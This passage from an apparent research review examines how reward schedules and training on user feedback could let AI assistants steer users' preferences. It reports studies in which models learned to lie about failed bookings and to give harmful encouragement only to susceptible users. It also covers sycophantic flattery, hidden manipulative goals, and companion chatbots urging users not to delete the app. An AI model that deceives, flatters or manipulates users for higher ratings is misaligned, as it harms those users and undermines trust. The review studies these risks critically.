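Dan and Loewenstein's challenge became the Choice Engineering Competition. The organisers recruited 3,521 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them a cent for each reward they found. Researchers could enter fixed schedules, which were the same for every player, or adaptive algorithms, which responded to each player's choices. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winner, an adaptive algorithm called RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"). Its 262 players chose the target over the other button 69.8% of the time.

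RaCaS relied on people's liking for patterns. As long as a player kept choosing the target button, rewards came at regular intervals that grew longer step by step, so there was always a pattern to work out. If the player tried the other button, the pattern stopped until the player had gone back to the target for a while. The idea came from watching colleagues test early versions. According to the winners' account, *Behind RaCaS*, these colleagues kept saying they had figured out the logic, and they seemed to enjoy that as much as the rewards.

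Shani-Narkiss and colleagues can't say exactly why regularity worked, because their experiment didn't separate the possible explanations. Players may have liked being able to predict the next reward, felt more in control, or avoided the button that seemed riskier.

### Psychological insight or a mathematical model?

The winners, Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, took the competition to show that an intuition about human psychology can beat formal models, which mostly leave out any liking for regularity. However, the organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that choice engineering was the most successful method. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) adds that the most effective schedule came from CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies, such as sticking with the last choice and following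 recent trends. This schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or on intuition.

These conclusions are consistent if they refer to different tracks of the competition. RaCaS beat every fixed schedule, so the CATIE schedule could only have come first among the fixed ones. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also say that an earlier version of the organisers' analysis covered the fixed track. On this reading, the CATIE schedule, which was based on a model, won the fixed track, and RaCaS, which was based on a psychological insight, won the adaptive track.

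Neither win settles which approach is better. The RaCaS team also entered fixed schedules built from rules of thumb, and *Behind RaCaS* reports that the best of them drew about 64% of choices to the target, which wasn't significantly different from the winner of that track. Dezfouli and colleagues' adaptive adversary, which came from a model, reached 70% under the same limit of 25 rewards per button, nearly the same as RaCaS. The two were tested on different people at different times, so the comparison is only rough. Still, a neural network and a hunch about patterns both reached about 70%, so responding to the player probably matters more than whether the method came from a model or a hunch.

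### What adapting to the player added

The two versions of RaCaS drew 70.4% and 69.2% of choices to the target, plausibly 2 to 8 percentage points more than the best fixed schedule. The best fixed schedules drew roughly 64% or 65%, so timing that was the same for everyone accounted for about 14 of the 20 points by which RaCaS exceeded an even split. Adapting to the individual added the other five or six.

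This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of tailoring, because RaCaS, unlike the fixed schedules, used an unfolding pattern as well as adapting. Dan and Loewenstein's simulations avoid this problem by optimising both kinds of schedule for the same simulated Q-learner. The fixed schedule drew 64% of the learner's choices and the adaptive one drew 70%, so tailoring added about six percentage points in the simulations too.

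A tailored schedule can also do worse than a crude one if it rests on a wrong idea of the person. Dan and Loewenstein optimised schedules for the CATIE model and tried them on the simulated Q-learner. It chose the target 53% of the time under the fixed schedule and 52% under the adaptive one, but 55% when all the target's rewards came first and all the other button's rewards came last. Dezfouli and colleagues found much the same in simulations. Their adversary for human players got a Q-learner to choose the target only 55% of the time, and an adversary trained on Q-learners reached 58% against the artificial human. An assistant that misjudged what Ruth responds to might therefore influence her less than one that praised all its users in the same way.

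All these algorithms adapted to what a player had done in the past few minutes. RaCaS had no information about who its players were, not even their age or sex. An assistant that remembers months of conversations would have far more information, but we don't know how much of it would be useful.

### What it cost the players

Someone who pressed the buttons at random would find 25 of the 50 rewards on average. RaCaS's players did no better, even though they were trying to find as many as possible. Players who chose the target between 40% and 60% of the time found 28 rewards on average, while the others found 24.6.

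The loss was self-reinforcing because the less often players tried the other button, the more rewards the algorithm could place there without their noticing. The few times they did try it, they usually found nothing, which seemed to confirm that it paid badly. Many of that button's rewards came in the final turns, when only players still willing to explore found them. The sums were trivial, a few cents each, but the players had ended up working against their one aim in the game.

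RaCaS would also have been hard to detect by counting rewards, because each button carried exactly 25. Anyone checking an assistant's logs for steering would have to look at when it gave rewards as well as how many it gave.

Players varied widely around the average of 69.8%. The effect size ($d$ = 1.16) implies that individual scores typically lay about 17 percentage points from that average. If the scores followed a bell curve, RaCaS failed with roughly one player in eight, who chose the target less than half the time, while others chose it almost every time. We couldn't predict from the average how strongly a particular person such as Ruth would respond.

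### Personalised exercise programmes

Exercise trials test tailoring on a behaviour that matters to people. They also tailor rewards in different ways, so they can show which information about a person is useful.

The largest trial let people tailor the reward themselves. *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy* (Dizon-Ross and Zucker, 2023) studied about 6,800 adults in Coimbatore, India, who had diabetes or high blood pressure. Some received a pedometer and encouragement. Others also earned 20 rupees of phone credit for each day they reached 12,000 steps. A third group could choose a target of 10,000, 12,000 or 14,000 steps, for 16, 18 or 20 rupees. J-PAL's *Exercise Incentives to Encourage Adults to Walk More in India*, a summary by a network of researchers who run such trials, reports that the fixed target added 528 steps a day. Letting people choose added another 420, at about the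 same cost.

That is an 80% larger effect, which makes tailoring look much more powerful than it did in the button game. But the size of the gain depends on how poorly a single target suits a varied group. Someone who walks 4,000 steps a day may not try for 12,000, while someone who already walks 13,000 collects the money without walking more. The menu dealt with both problems because it gave active people a reason to pick the harder target. When all three targets paid the same, active people tended to pick the easy ones, and the group walked no more than people with the fixed target.

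The trial also showed that a record of how much people had walked was more useful for setting targets than a personal profile. Assigning targets by how much people had walked beforehand worked about as well as letting them choose. Assigning them by age, gender and health measurements didn't, because these were poor predictors of how much someone walked. Dizon-Ross and Zucker also used machine learning to work out the best target for each person from everything they had recorded at the start, including steps, but this did only about as well as letting people choose. Ruth's assistant has a similar record of behaviour in its log of finished tasks.

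Letting people choose their own incentive scheme can make the results worse, as it did in two other studies that Dizon-Ross and Zucker cite. In one, students could choose a scheme that paid them for meditating only if they did it three days in a row. Dizon-Ross and Zucker suspect that such a scheme is harder to judge than a simple target.

An algorithm can also keep adjusting a person's goal. In *Adaptive goal setting and financial incentives*, Adams, Hurley and colleagues (2017) gave about 48 of 96 inactive adults a new step goal every day, based on their own previous nine days. The program chose a step count that the person had reached on about four in ten of those days. For someone whose recent days ranged from 1,250 to 10,103 steps, the goal might be 5,900. The other participants had a fixed daily goal of 10,000 steps.

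Over four months, people with the fixed goal gained slightly more on average (2,630 extra steps a day against 2,149), though chance could explain the difference. But their gains wore off more than twice as fast, and people with personal goals were ahead by the end. The way rewards were given made a bigger difference on average than the type of goal. Half the participants got praise and a dollar's worth of points each time they met a goal, and they gained 746 more steps a day than those who received a similar sum in monthly payments just for taking part. In a later year-long trial with 512 adults, personal goals raised the odds that someone got some brisk exercise on a given day more than fixed goals did, and prompt rewards again worked better than delayed ones.

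The rewards an assistant can offer are mostly words. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) tested text messages on 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. For 24 weeks, one group got daily messages picked at random from a stock of feedback and encouragement. A second group got messages from the same stock, but an algorithm chose them by learning which types and times of day were followed by more walking in each person. A third group got only a weekly question about their mood. Daily steps rose by 19% with the algorithm's messages, 1.6% with random ones and 3.9% with the weekly question.

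Tailoring may not account for all of the 19% increase, even though the random messages had no effect. The algorithm could choose to send nothing but did so much less often than random selection did, so its group received more messages. That group had also started lowest, at about 3,200 steps a day compared with 3,700 in the random group, and the two finished within about 50 steps of each other. Part of the increase may therefore just be people returning to their usual level.

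The algorithm sent plain step counts considerably more often than the random group received them, but it sent step counts with a comment such as "Great job!" no more often. People seem to have walked more after receiving what cognitive evaluation theory calls information than after praise, though the trial didn't directly compare the two.

More superficial tailoring did little. *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* (Atluri, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) followed 108 heart patients for six months. Four times a day, a program decided at random whether to send each patient a text encouraging them to move, and about half of the texts used the patient's name. In the first month, texts raised steps in the following hour by 17% among people wearing one brand of watch and by 10% among people wearing another, though the second estimate is uncertain.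 Using the patient's name made no difference to the effect, and the time of day made no consistent difference.

Messages fitted to a person's situation can lose their effect quickly. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, the plan for a newer trial, describes a six-week study called HeartSteps in which activity suggestions tailored to the moment raised step counts by 24% compared with sending nothing. The effect came mainly at the beginning. A system that adapts could try something new when a message stops working, which may be why the personal goals in Adams and colleagues' study held up better than the fixed one.

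### Why a steered choice isn't a changed value

The buttons in the game mean nothing to players, so an algorithm doesn't have to overcome anything they already care about. Ruth would weigh a compliment against years of friendship, which should make her harder to steer. But her assistant has years to try to influence her, whereas a player makes only 100 choices and finishes within minutes.

The players didn't play another round without rewards, so we don't know whether their preference would have lasted even ten more presses. The exercise results are step counts from periods when people were still receiving the money or messages. They don't show why people walked, so they support the weak claim but don't test the strong one.

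The button game may not have changed what the players liked. They wanted money throughout. They had seen one button pay more often than the other, so they reasonably concluded that it was better, but the algorithm had misled them. If someone had shown them the full list of rewards, most would presumably have started using both buttons. Ruth might react the same way if she learned that her assistant had timed its praise to keep her at her desk. But if she understood exactly how it had done this and still put work first, for reasons she could give, a false belief about the rewards would no longer be enough to explain her choice.

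## Why might an assistant steer users with rewards when nobody intends it?

In the button game, researchers picked a target and built an algorithm to steer people towards it. An assistant could steer how Ruth spends her evenings without anyone at an AI company picking a target for her. If the company trains its assistant on how users respond, and praise for her work changes how she responds, training can make that praise more common.

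OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this kind of training works. The model writes answers to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. A company could also score the model on whether people come back or how long they keep talking.

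Ratings, retention and conversation length measure what the user does, and an assistant can raise them by serving Ruth better or by changing her. Her usage figures could show the same rise from January to June whether the assistant had got better at explaining contracts or she had started spending her evenings on contracts instead of with friends.

### A toy case

Suppose Ruth has two projects, a book and a garden, and splits her attention equally between them. She often asks the assistant about the book and rarely about the garden. Let $w$ be the share of her attention that goes to the book. She has $1 + 4w$ chats with the assistant a week, so she starts with three. Each week the assistant can praise her for working on the book, and each week of praise raises $w$ by 0.01 from the next week on.

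A system trained to maximise this week's chats gains nothing from praise, because $w$ doesn't move until next week. But suppose the training counts chats over $H$ weeks. Praising her every week then adds

$$0.04\,\bigl(0 + 1 + \dots + (H-1)\bigr) = 0.02\,H(H-1)$$

chats to the total, so the gain grows roughly with the square of the number of weeks.

| Weeks counted | Chats without praise | Extra chats from praise | Share of attention on the book in the last week |
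|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.04 | 51% |
| 10 | 30 | 1.8 | 59% |
| 25 | 75 | 12 | 74% |
| 50 | 150 | 49 | 99% |

After 50 weeks Ruth has all but given up the garden. Nobody had anything against gardening; it just produced fewer chats.

Most of the gain comes from the lasting effect of the praise. If each week of praise raised $w$ only for the following week, 50 weeks would add about two chats instead of 49. Training that counts results over a long period therefore favours lasting changes in a person far more than temporary ones. However, the toy case is no evidence for the strong claim, because assuming that praise has a lasting effect is close to assuming that claim. It shows only what training would favour if the claim were true.

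A small immediate loss of chats wouldn't remove the incentive either. Suppose the praise irritates Ruth enough that she has half a chat fewer in each week she gets it. A system that counts her chats over 13 weeks or fewer would get the most by never praising her. Over 50 weeks, it would get the most by praising her for the first 37 and then stopping, for a net gain of about 27 chats.

### When the AI can change the person who judges it

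Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general version of this problem. Designers usually train an AI as if people had one fixed reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the rule depends on the person's cognitive state, $\theta$, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the situation. If the person scores each step as they see it at the time, the total over $H$ steps is

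$$U = R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1) + R_{\theta_2}(s_2, a_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(s_H, a_H)$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the AI does in it, and $R_{\theta_t}$ is the person's scoring rule at that moment. One way to raise this total is to move the person into a state in which they give higher scores.

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob initially scores this at −100, but seeing the material turns him into a believer, who scores it at +100. An AI that plans three or more steps ahead will always convert him. The original Bob never wants to see such material, even if he were to become a believer, while the converted Bob always wants to see it. Nothing the AI can do is best by the standards of both the original and the converted Bob, and Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.

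They also prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and no way back to the original one. If the person's average score after the change can be higher than the best average without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. The toy case is similar because Ruth has five chats a week instead of three once she thinks only about her book.

Keeping the planning period short rules out slow influence, but it can also hide the later harm from influence that works at once. Clickbait gets a click today but loses the user's trust later, and Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer periods. OpenAI faced a similar choice in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them more than the facts warranted. The company said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had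 focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help against flattery that people tire of, but it wouldn't prevent praise that gradually makes Ruth easier to satisfy, and might encourage it.

Carroll and colleagues then ask what an AI should maximise once its designers admit that people change. They compare eight answers:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it can go wrong |
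|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's, at each moment | The AI gains by making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, looking back | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI can hold people to preferences they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the person they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on that path, and some unwanted influence remains |
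| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | The AI can often do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's, one step at a time | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can lead the person away from it |
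| ParetoUD | Everyone the person could become | Often only doing nothing is acceptable to all of them |

Initial reward can lead an AI to steer users against their interests, though it sounds like the safest of these because an AI that serves Ruth's present preferences seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

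ParetoUD is their own proposal. It lets the AI influence someone only if every version of that person the AI could bring about would rate the outcome at least as highly as if the AI had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be made better for one version without being made worse for another. Ruth's evening praise would pass only if the Ruth who puts friends first and the Ruth who puts work first both preferred it to no intervention. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes.

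None of the eight both prevents unwanted influence and leaves the AI useful in every case. An AI that may never change people can't teach them or act as a therapist, but if it may change them, somebody has to decide which changes are welcome, and that can't be settled mathematically. The same numbers used for Bob could describe a man who dreads exercise and comes to love it, and many people would be glad if an AI had got him started.

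These small, constructed examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues point out that people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing preferences, and are cautiously optimistic that AI could too. Their definitions also depend on a baseline trajectory, meaning how the person's preferences would have developed if the AI had done nothing. It is hard to say what doing nothing would be for an assistant. If Ruth's assistant stopped praising her after a year, she might well take the silence as criticism.

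### Social reward hacking

Reward hacking is when an AI scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to relationships. In social reward hacking, an AI uses social cues, such as flattery, to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in order to earn short-term rewards, at the expense of the user's long-term psychological well-being. The rewards might be longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings. Kirk and colleagues also mention companion chatbots from the company Replika that tried to talk users out of deleting the app.

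By this definition, Ruth's change in preference from the garden to the book would count only if it was bad for her in the long run. The definition is also too narrow in referring to short-term rewards, because in the toy case the incentive appears when the training counts many weeks.

Kirk and colleagues suspect that social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the AI nor the user intends it. People can learn to guard against a scammer, but a side effect of a relationship they enjoy is harder to notice.

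### What models learned from users' feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Harmful behaviour increased in all four settings, which covered personal problems, travel and other bookings, risky decisions and politics. For instance, the model learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded, because the simulated users gave poor ratings when they heard about errors.

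In that experiment every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. So for conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users susceptible, meaning they gave good ratings when the model encouraged something harmful. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and gave harmful encouragement to them, but behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change after the training.

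Nobody had designed the model to treat people differently. The tailoring came from applying a single scoring rule to users who responded differently. Similarly, if Ruth rates an assistant more highly when it praises her work, and her neighbour rates it more highly when it praises his thrift, training on those ratings could teach it to give each of them the praise they prefer.

The setting most like the toy case involved risky decisions. Simulated users decided what to do partway through the conversation, and those who took the risk had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would take the risk and later rate it highly. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up was unrealistic, and they ran no experiments with real users. Because simulated users have no friends or hobbies to neglect, the results show what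 training can teach a model but don't show how that model would affect a person's values.

Reading the model's reasoning would have done little to reveal an intention to manipulate. When the researchers let a trained model think before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

Meta has tried training on approval from real people. Users of its assistant can put a heart on an answer, which they do for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a program on a million past answers to predict which answers would get a heart. They then used its predictions, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, to train two new versions of the assistant. They chose hearts partly because hearts were correlated with retention. New users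 whose share of hearted first-day messages was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version that gave hearts less weight received 9.7% more of them than the original, and the version that gave them more weight received 28% more. Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Both versions sounded more cheerful, but their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

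After training on hearts, both versions of the assistant asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and the one that gave hearts more weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished. People often leave a heart when they sign off, so the model had learned that saying goodbye gets hearts. What a model learns depends on exactly what its developers measure, and the result can be the opposite of the longer conversations that a critic of "engagement" would expect. Han and colleagues didn't study whether the cheerful versions changed the people who used them.

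### Training a model to be pleasant

Flattery can also increase when developers don't train on users' reactions. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models to show 15 "values", one at a time, using examples from four existing collections of preferred and rejected answers. These values are traits that show in a model's writing, such as empathy, curiosity or honesty. Whichever trait they trained, the models' language became more empathetic and validating on average, even with traits such as privacy and legality, which have no obvious connection with making the user feel good.

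Arora and colleagues describe the result as more sycophantic because another AI model, acting as judge, found more human-like and validating language. This doesn't show that the models agreed with false statements. They also warn that training in some traits can make a model more addictive, but they didn't measure how people used the models. At least some of the measurements came from models that had also been instructed to show the trait, so training may account for only part of the change. The training also had benefits, since models trained for empathy or honesty refused harmful requests more often. The finding suggests that a company could make Ruth's assistant kind and open-minded for good reasons and end up with one that validates whatever she spends her evening on.

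### Why training may not have this effect

Published training methods cover much shorter periods than the 50 weeks in the toy case. Han and colleagues predicted the reaction to a single answer, and found that a long-term measure such as retention can be much harder to model. Williams and colleagues mostly trained on one or two exchanges. When they tried up to ten, harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly, but they attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to change it. To learn the strategy in the toy case, a system would have to connect praise in January with chats in December, despite everything else that happened to Ruth in between.

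So today's assistants probably have little training incentive to change Ruth slowly, but they could still do it by accident. If praise gets better ratings from users on the day they receive it, training will favour praise for that reason alone, and any lasting effect on Ruth would be a by-product.

Subscriptions may also give companies a reason to make assistants useful rather than absorbing. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It argues that people who get real help will want to stay subscribed. But a Ruth who cares only about her book may be just as willing to renew as one whose assistant is unusually good, so a company can't distinguish the two cases by its subscription income. Most people also don't pay. Willison (2026) quotes the analyst Benedict Evans,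 who said that 90% or more of ChatGPT users don't pay and saw advertising as partly a way to cover the cost of serving them and partly a way to deepen their engagement.

Developers can filter feedback before they train on it, or give it less weight. Meta's more cautious version got more hearts without the repeated goodbyes, but was slightly less helpful. Williams and colleagues used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. But in the booking experiment, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking instead. A filter for harmful answers would be even less likely to catch Ruth's praise, because no single compliment is harmful.

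### What companies have said about their training

The best-documented public case is the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because most evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release.

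Retention also played a part in that decision. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*) that people in the trial were more likely to return daily to this version than to the others. A company that releases whichever version brings more people back is selecting for retention, even if it never trains the model on that. But a short trial would mostly select for what pleases people immediately. In the toy case, two weeks of praise add less than 1% to Ruth's chats.

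User feedback remained important afterwards. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report that ziyunli quotes on a personal website. Engineers kept relying on such signals for later updates, although some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT circulated a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called for "better use of user signals".

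Other decisions went against maximising engagement. OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, although about 0.1% of users still chose it every day and some were deeply attached to it. Fortune (2026) reports that these attached users complained that the newer model had guardrails to discourage that kind of relationship. In May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) described a new default model that asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. But it also drew on more of what ChatGPT knew about each user, which gives an assistant more information for tailoring its praise.

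Neither of the two companies in these accounts has published the full set of signals behind its current assistant or how much each signal counts. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, and that it was developing better measures of long-term usefulness. It didn't say whether those measures would distinguish a user it had helped from one whose priorities had changed.

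## What do AI assistants already reward, and how has it changed users?

AI assistants give most of their rewards in words. An assistant may say "That's great to hear!" before it answers, or tell someone who describes a quarrel that they were right. Some companion and tutoring apps also give points or count streaks, as Duolingo does for language practice. Experiments have mostly tested the words, and they show how approval, persuasion or help from an AI affects people over a few minutes or weeks, much less time than Ruth has spent with her assistant.

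### Which plans earn praise

An assistant's praise can direct users towards one activity rather than another only if it praises some plans more than others. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (Peterson, 2024) tested whether models do this by telling six of them what a user intended to do, without asking them anything. The plans ranged from promoting a news source on social media to lying to a partner. GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the six, also scored the replies, including its own, as +1 for praise or encouragement, 0 for neutral information and −1 for criticism.

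For 108 everyday actions, Peterson also gave the models the opposite plan, such as being a bad person instead of a good one, and subtracted its score from the original plan's. A model that praised both equally would score zero. The correlation between the models' scores and 234 people's ratings of the same actions ranged from 0.65 for Llama 3 to 0.81 for GPT-3.5-turbo, where 1 would mean that a model ranked the actions exactly as people did.

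The models also tended to favour reliable news sources. For most models, a source's reliability predicted praise better than its political leaning, although Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5 somewhat preferred left-leaning sources. Among 398 politicians and other leaders, Peterson found no sign that models favoured those from their makers' countries.

The models differed more in how often they praised or criticised the user. Most did so in over 70% of replies about news sources, but Claude 3 Sonnet did so in only 35%. In replies about ethical actions, it did so about as often as the others.

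These models praised some plans and not others, but the pattern was the same for every user and mostly matched ordinary morality. Peterson tested one plan at a time, so the results don't show how a model would respond when a user has to choose between two good things, such as finishing a report and having dinner with friends. That is the kind of choice where selective praise could affect Ruth's priorities. The models also date from mid-2024, and their makers have since replaced them.

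### Approval for almost anything

Models give approval less selectively when people describe what they have already done or ask for advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. It also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was therefore an extreme case of something many assistants did.

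Differences in wording could explain why models side with forum users who behaved badly, while Peterson's models criticised unkind plans. Peterson's statements were blunt, whereas people who write to the forum explain what led them to act as they did, and the model has only their side of the story.

Memory may make assistants more sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites recent evidence that personalisation can increase sycophancy directly. It adds that an assistant that remembers a user's past decisions and moods could make the user feel understood without any flattery. The paper also cites an analysis of tens of thousands of real conversations, published by Anthropic, which found that assistants were most often sycophantic about relationships. Some of those users had pushed for validation.

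Approving of everything a user does probably affects their values differently from praising selectively. If Ruth were deciding whether to skip dinner to keep working, a sycophantic assistant would support whichever option she was leaning toward and strengthen that preference. Her own assistant praises only finished tasks, so it always encourages her to finish tasks.

### Effects on judgement and confidence

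Cheng and colleagues also tested how this approval affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model over eight rounds of chat.

After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. In one of the two experiments with imagined quarrels, the researchers told some people that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. This made no significant difference to how they judged the conflict.

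In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for a reason in the conversations. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider their point of view. Something similar could happen to Ruth without flattery. If her evening review covers only her tasks, she has one more conversation each day in which her friends don't come up.

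These experiments measured intentions straight after the conversation, so they don't show whether anyone went on to apologise. They also don't separate the effect of approval from the effect of criticism. In the imagined quarrels, the comparison group read that they were in the wrong, and this may have made them more willing to apologise, which would explain some of the gap between the groups.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar effect in politics. Their three experiments involved 3,285 people, four models and four political topics. According to Tech Policy Press, people first said how strongly they supported gun control, for example, and how certain they were, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to different chatbots. Talking to sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased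 their confidence. PsyPost reports that people also became more inclined to see themselves as better than average, and that they enjoyed these chatbots because of the validation.

A person who supports gun control more strongly after such a chat has become surer of an opinion they already held, but their values might not have changed. The inflated self-image also may not build up with use. After Ibrahim and colleagues exposed people to a sycophantic assistant for three weeks, those people were no more likely than users of a neutral one to rate themselves above the average person.

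### Assistants with a hidden goal

Other researchers have given assistants goals hidden from the user. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and the UK discuss an everyday problem with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. For some people, the model had a harmful goal, such as making them rely on it emotionally or spend money. Another was to put productivity ahead of well-being by treating overwork as normal and encouraging comparisons with other people. For others, the model had a helpful counterpart to one of these goals, such as encouraging rest. For a third group, it had no hidden goal.

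Before and after the chat, people rated their agreement with a relevant statement from 0 to 100. Those whose assistant had a harmful goal moved about ten points towards it on average. The helpful goals had no clear effect, perhaps because people already agreed with them and their ratings had little room to rise. When the assistant had no hidden goal, the average change was between one and two points. The ten-point figure is an average over all the harmful goals, so we can't infer from it how far the case for overwork alone moved people. Individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points.

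Personalisation made no significant difference. Half the assistants had a profile of the user, including their values and personality. When the assistants had harmful goals, users of those with a profile moved 10.4 points, compared with 9.7 for users of those without one. This is evidence against the idea that tailoring makes an assistant much more persuasive, but the tailoring drew only on a questionnaire and one conversation, whereas Ruth's assistant has a year of her reactions. In the walking trial in India, a personal profile was less useful than a record of past behaviour.

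In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested choices as well as beliefs. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or personal problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some consulted a neutral assistant, while others consulted one that secretly promoted a harmful option, either with or without a list of psychological tactics to use.

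On the personal problems, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 13% with the neutral one. On the purchases, they did so in about 60% of cases with the manipulative assistants. The paper gives both 28% and 36% for the neutral assistant on purchases, but the gap is large either way.

Giving the assistant the list of tactics made little difference to how often people switched. When it had the list, it mostly chose pleasant tactics. For personal problems, it used pleasure induction in 46% of its replies and guilt trips in only 5%. More than three-quarters of the people with a manipulative assistant described it as helpful. Some noticed signs of an ulterior motive, particularly when discussing purchases.

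In both studies, the assistant could argue for its goal, leave out information or make one option sound better, so the studies are better evidence that an assistant can persuade people than that its praise can persuade them. The decisions in Sabour and colleagues' trial were also imaginary, so participants who took bad advice lost nothing.

### Three weeks of approval

Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to testing repeated approval. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Over three weeks, those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The neutral assistant gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, which avoids the problem with the comparison group in Cheng and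 colleagues' study of imagined quarrels.

By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant only slightly preferred asking close friends and family for personal advice over asking the assistant. Their preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than that of people with the neutral assistant. The sycophantic assistant's users were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. This effect size of 0.20 puts their average user at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group.

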